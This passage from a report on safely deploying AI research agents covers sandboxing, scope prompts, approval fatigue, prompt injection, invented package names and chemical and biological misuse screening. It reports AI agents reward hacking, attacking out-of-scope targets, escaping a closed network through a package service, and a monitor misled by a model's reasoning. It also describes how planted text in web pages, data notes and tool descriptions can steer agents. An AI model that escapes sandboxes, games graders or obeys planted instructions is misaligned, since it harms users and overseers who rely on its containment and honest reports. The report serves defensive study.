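It is weaker evidence about the real incidents. All 80 environments were exploitable, whereas Anthropic flagged just over 10% of its normal training environments for problems of any kind in a spring review. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor, and Anthropic's later assessment found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

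The trained model misbehaved when it had a clear grader to satisfy but otherwise appeared to behave well, so ordinary tests gave little sign of the problem. This matters for research agents because any search for a higher score includes a grader. An agent that seems careful when it summarises papers may act differently when an evaluator ranks its programs.

### Closed networks, hidden keys and stated scope

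Anthropic now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to run security tests without internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's own API, and the partner should verify this before every test. Similarly, AISI staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

Anthropic also recommends keeping API keys outside the sandbox. One way is to use a proxy, a program that passes requests between the sandbox and an outside service. Suppose the ecologist's agent needs records from a national bird database. Its script sends the proxy a request without a key. The proxy checks that the request goes to the right database and only reads data, then adds the key, forwards the request and returns the records. The agent can still misuse any access the proxy allows, so the key should also have only the permissions the experiment needs.

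The prompt should state which systems the agent may use, what it may do there and what is off limits. Anthropic recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a configuration mistake makes the claim false, a model that reaches a real website has reason to think the website is simulated. The prompts in all four of Anthropic's incidents included this claim, and none stated which systems were in scope.

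Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests that telling a model what is in scope helps, but this cannot replace a closed network. In one simulation, the model trained on exploitable environments attacked outside targets even though it had been told that none were in scope.

### What the limits cost

The most common problem with a closed network is a failed download, such as a missing software package or a new release of a dataset. Researchers can install the likely packages in advance, but they can't foresee every one. Allowing only certain connections, as Lu and colleagues suggest for Semantic Scholar, is more convenient, but an agent might use any of them to get out of the closed network. OpenAI had given its isolated agents access to an internal service for installing packages, and they misused it to reach the internet.

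Limits also slow the work. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built better monitoring. For a laboratory, the delays are usually smaller, such as an afternoon spent setting up a container. Copying two terabytes of microscope images takes nearly three hours at 200 megabytes per second. Read-only access to the originals avoids that wait, if an independent backup already exists.

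A looser setup can also have benefits. Lu and colleagues forgot to create a results folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the agent noticed and fixed the error. An agent can make repairs like this in a sandbox with its own working folder, without the internet or access to anyone else's files. Such repairs are therefore a good reason to give the agent freedom inside the sandbox, but a weak reason to give it access to anything outside.

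Reading approval requests takes attention, and people may stop doing it. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times in a week and two of the requests would do damage. At 20 seconds each, reading them all takes just over an hour. If the researcher reads only one in ten and approves the rest, there is a 99% chance that they approve at least one harmful request without reading it. Even people whose job is to review warnings can dismiss them too easily. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

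Software can take over some of this work. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But automatic checks can be misled. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

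It therefore makes sense to let the agent do anything to disposable files in a closed sandbox, and to require approval only for actions that delete original data, spend money or affect someone else's system. With ten requests a week instead of 200, the researcher has time to read each one. A request worded as "Delete 41,000 of 43,000 records?" is also much easier to judge than a page of code.

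## Hostile inputs and hazardous experiments

Other people can also cause an agent to do harm. An outsider can plant text or software where the agent will find it, and a user can ask it for help with dangerous work, such as making a chemical weapon.

### Why an agent may obey its data

Suppose a soil scientist asks an agent whether biochar, a charcoal that farmers mix into soil, raises crop yields. The agent searches the web, reads 60 papers and reanalyses a public dataset. Everything it reads goes into the same sequence of tokens as the scientist's question. Markers show where each tool result begins and ends, and training teaches the model to prioritise the user's words, but the network processes all the tokens in the same way. A sentence inside a tool result can therefore work as an instruction, which makes prompt injection possible.

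Ordinary software can avoid a similar problem by sending a database its command and its data separately, so the database stores a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned for this reason that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model.

In the soil scientist's project, a biochar seller could hide instructions in a web page for AI agents to treat unfavourable trials as unreliable. The agent might then leave nine of the 60 papers out of its review, and the review would still look complete.

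An attacker could use a note supplied with the dataset to tell the agent to drop certain field sites. This is harder to defend against because honest notes also contain instructions like this, such as to ignore a rain gauge that broke in 2019. An agent that ignored all instructions in its data would often analyse the data wrongly.

A tool's description enters the context before the agent acts, and it can influence the agent even if the agent never uses the tool. The description of a malicious unit converter could direct the agent to include the scientist's unpublished measurements in its calls. The owner of an MCP server can also change a description after a lab has approved it, so the harness should keep a copy of the approved text and stop if the description changes.

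These attacks may leave no sign in the final report. The execution log would contain the planted text, but 60 papers come to several hundred thousand tokens, and few people will read them all.

### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 15 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded against GPT-6 Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different attacks and safeguards, so these figures don't establish that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection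 test.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time.

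Safeguards have improved since then. Attacks on Opus 4.8 working in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to a later VentureBeat report. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to attacks that were not tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a Claude Code setting that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If the 720 runs were independent, those attacks would be unlikely to succeed more than about 0.4% of the time. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The attack used a web page with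 no harmful instructions, so a filter that looks for them could easily have missed it.

The programmer Willison (2026) draws a similar conclusion from another challenge, in which 6,000 attempts failed. Willison thinks training has made such attacks much harder but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

### Training models and limiting the damage

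OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In the company's own tests with GPT-Red, the success rate of indirect attacks fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, but a model may well improve most against the kind of attacker it trained against.

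Another OpenAI test resembles a literature search. An agent with a browsing task could not reach the internet but could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

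Since training cannot stop every attack, the harness should limit what a successful one can do. For the biochar review, one agent could read the papers and record the crop, the number of plots and the change in yield on a fixed form, with no other tools. A second agent, which never sees the papers, could analyse the forms. Planted text might still falsify a number on a form, but it could not make the first agent send files anywhere.

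A script can catch missing studies by comparing the papers found with the papers used and printing the reason for each exclusion. The soil scientist can check nine reasons in a few minutes. Astra's standard instructions require it to ask for approval before some consequential actions, such as certain messages and purchases, but that requirement doesn't cover a biased literature review, which involves no such action.

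### Packages that do not exist

An agent that needs extra software usually installs a package from a public collection, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload packages to either collection, and neither reviews first-time uploads. Installing a package can run its code immediately, with all the permissions of the agent's account.

Models sometimes invent package names. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the install command installs the attacker's software instead of failing. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

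Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often language models invent package names. They took some programming questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and had a language model write others from the descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected package names from the installation commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the package lists of PyPI and npm.

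Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were of invented packages, with 205,474 different names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers took 500 of the questions that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In these repeats, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never reappeared. Recurring names are the most useful to an attacker.

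Newer models still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. The best 2024 model had a rate of 3.59%, so commercial models have hardly improved, though the open model has caught up. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained an invented name, so a lab that generates 100 scripts can expect two or three to contain one.

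All five models invented the same 104 package names, perhaps because they were trained on the same tutorials. Some packages have one name for installation and another for use in code, such as scikit-learn, which is imported as sklearn. Models trained on a tutorial that mixes up two such names can all make the same mistake.

Only 25 of the 2,282 package names the models invented had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those 25 packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

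The five models answered without looking anything up. Trend Micro found that coding agents with web search or live package checks invent fewer package names, but still invent some. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieving relevant information before answering cut the hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models, some very small. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to rule out invented names by monitoring the model as it writes, much as constrained decoding rules out invalid tool calls.

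Checking that a package name exists is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names their detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

Invented package names can also spread from agent to agent. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name to a batch of 47 skills, which are instruction files that agents load for particular tasks. A model had written the files, apparently without human review, and people copied them until 237 code repositories contained the name. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 with an empty package, which then had one to four downloads on most days. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the skills, although download counts cannot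 prove this.

Skill files can be malicious as well as mistaken. Vaughan (2026) describes research in which a planted skill steered a coding agent towards an attacker's package during routine work. Agents may also refer to skills that don't exist. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Vaughan, 2026) reports on a study that tested for this with 15,000 prompts and 12 combinations of models and agents.

### Pinned versions and approved lists

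A lab can pin a package by recording its exact version and a hash, which is a value computed from the file's contents. The installer then rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. This protects the lab if an attacker takes over a good package and releases a harmful update, but not if the package was already malicious when the lab pinned it.

With an approved list, someone at the lab checks each package once, and the agent can install only from the lab's own copies. If the agent invents a package name, the installation fails even if an attacker has registered that name, so nobody has to detect that it was invented. A soil scientist may have to wait a day for a new statistics package, but an approved list with pinned versions also makes it easier to rerun the analysis next year with the same software.

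### Chemical and biological misuse

A model without tools can give advice about a dangerous experiment, but the user has to judge whether the advice is right. An agent can use a search tool to fill gaps in the model's knowledge, and simulators and prediction software to reject plans that would fail, which saves the user time and materials. If it has an account with a supplier or a cloud laboratory, it can also place orders.

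The developers of the early chemistry agents recognised that users might ask for dangerous substances. In 2023, Coscientist's developers asked it how to make 11 illegal drugs and known chemical weapons. It offered a synthesis for four and refused the other seven, five of them after looking up the substance. Search therefore helped the agent recognise danger. ChemCrow has a built-in check that stops it if a requested compound is on a list of chemical weapons and their precursors, but the check cannot catch dangerous compounds that are missing from the list.

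Models are now far more capable than the GPT-4 inside those agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

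These are opinions about time saved. The plans were poor, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. The company says the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise. This is only partly reassuring, because known weapons can also kill many people.

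### Screening requests, orders and experiments

Screening can stop dangerous work when someone asks a model for help, orders materials or books an experiment. The table shows what each kind can cover.

| Where | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The conversation and tool calls | Work done with another company's model or an open one |
| DNA supplier | The sequence and the customer | Harmful sequences unlike any on record |
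| Chemical supplier | The substance, the amount and the customer | Common chemicals bought for a harmful purpose |
| Cloud laboratory | The protocol and the samples | Samples that are not what their labels claim |

Screening requests at the model can stop a hazardous project early, but it also blocks legitimate research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that requests on some risky topics would go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had cut the blocks on biology by about 85% while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

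False alarms are hard to avoid when real threats are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a screen catches 99% of the dangerous requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Then only about one in 1,000 flagged requests is dangerous.

Checking who the user is can reduce this problem. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public model has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is the same model with fewer restrictions. Some users may still bypass the safeguards, and the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that UK AISI has done so in testing.

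A DNA supplier can compare each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms. This comparison becomes less reliable as models get better at designing proteins, because a harmful new design may not resemble any known sequence. Suppliers can also check customers, but an agent that orders through a respected university's account will pass that check, even if it is following instructions that someone planted in its input. The university should therefore have a named person approve each purchase of DNA or hazardous chemicals.

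A cloud laboratory is in the best position to see the whole experiment because it receives both the instructions and the materials, but it still has to check them. When Coscientist ran its caffeine analysis at Emerald Cloud Lab, no automatic check caught the air bubble in the instrument. A laboratory that runs thousands of protocols without close human attention could also miss a dangerous one, particularly if each step looks ordinary.

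If three screens each missed 10% of dangerous projects, and their errors were independent, only 0.1% would get past all three. Real screens are less independent, because two that rely on the same list of dangerous substances will both miss any substance not on it.

### Are skill and materials still the main barrier?

Sceptics argue that information was never the hardest part of making a weapon, since a person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot does not supply.

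Laboratory experience supports much of this argument. Published semiconductor recipes may fail in another laboratory's furnace, and Claude relied on Genentech's researchers to recognise that foaming samples were a physical problem. The low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 also suggest that a novice who followed its plans would often fail.

However, robots can do some of the work that once required manual skill, and agents are starting to diagnose problems at the bench, as Google's did with the film of dye in its pipette tips. Customers of a cloud laboratory need neither that skill nor their own equipment. These examples come from legitimate laboratories with willing experts nearby, so they don't show what a novice could achieve alone.

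Skill and materials probably remain the larger barrier for someone working alone, but skill is a weaker barrier than materials because an agent can explain a failed step and a robot can perform it. An agent still needs a supplier or a laboratory to produce a controlled chemical or a strand of DNA. As agents improve, protection will therefore depend more on whether suppliers and laboratories check the products they sell and the experiments they run.
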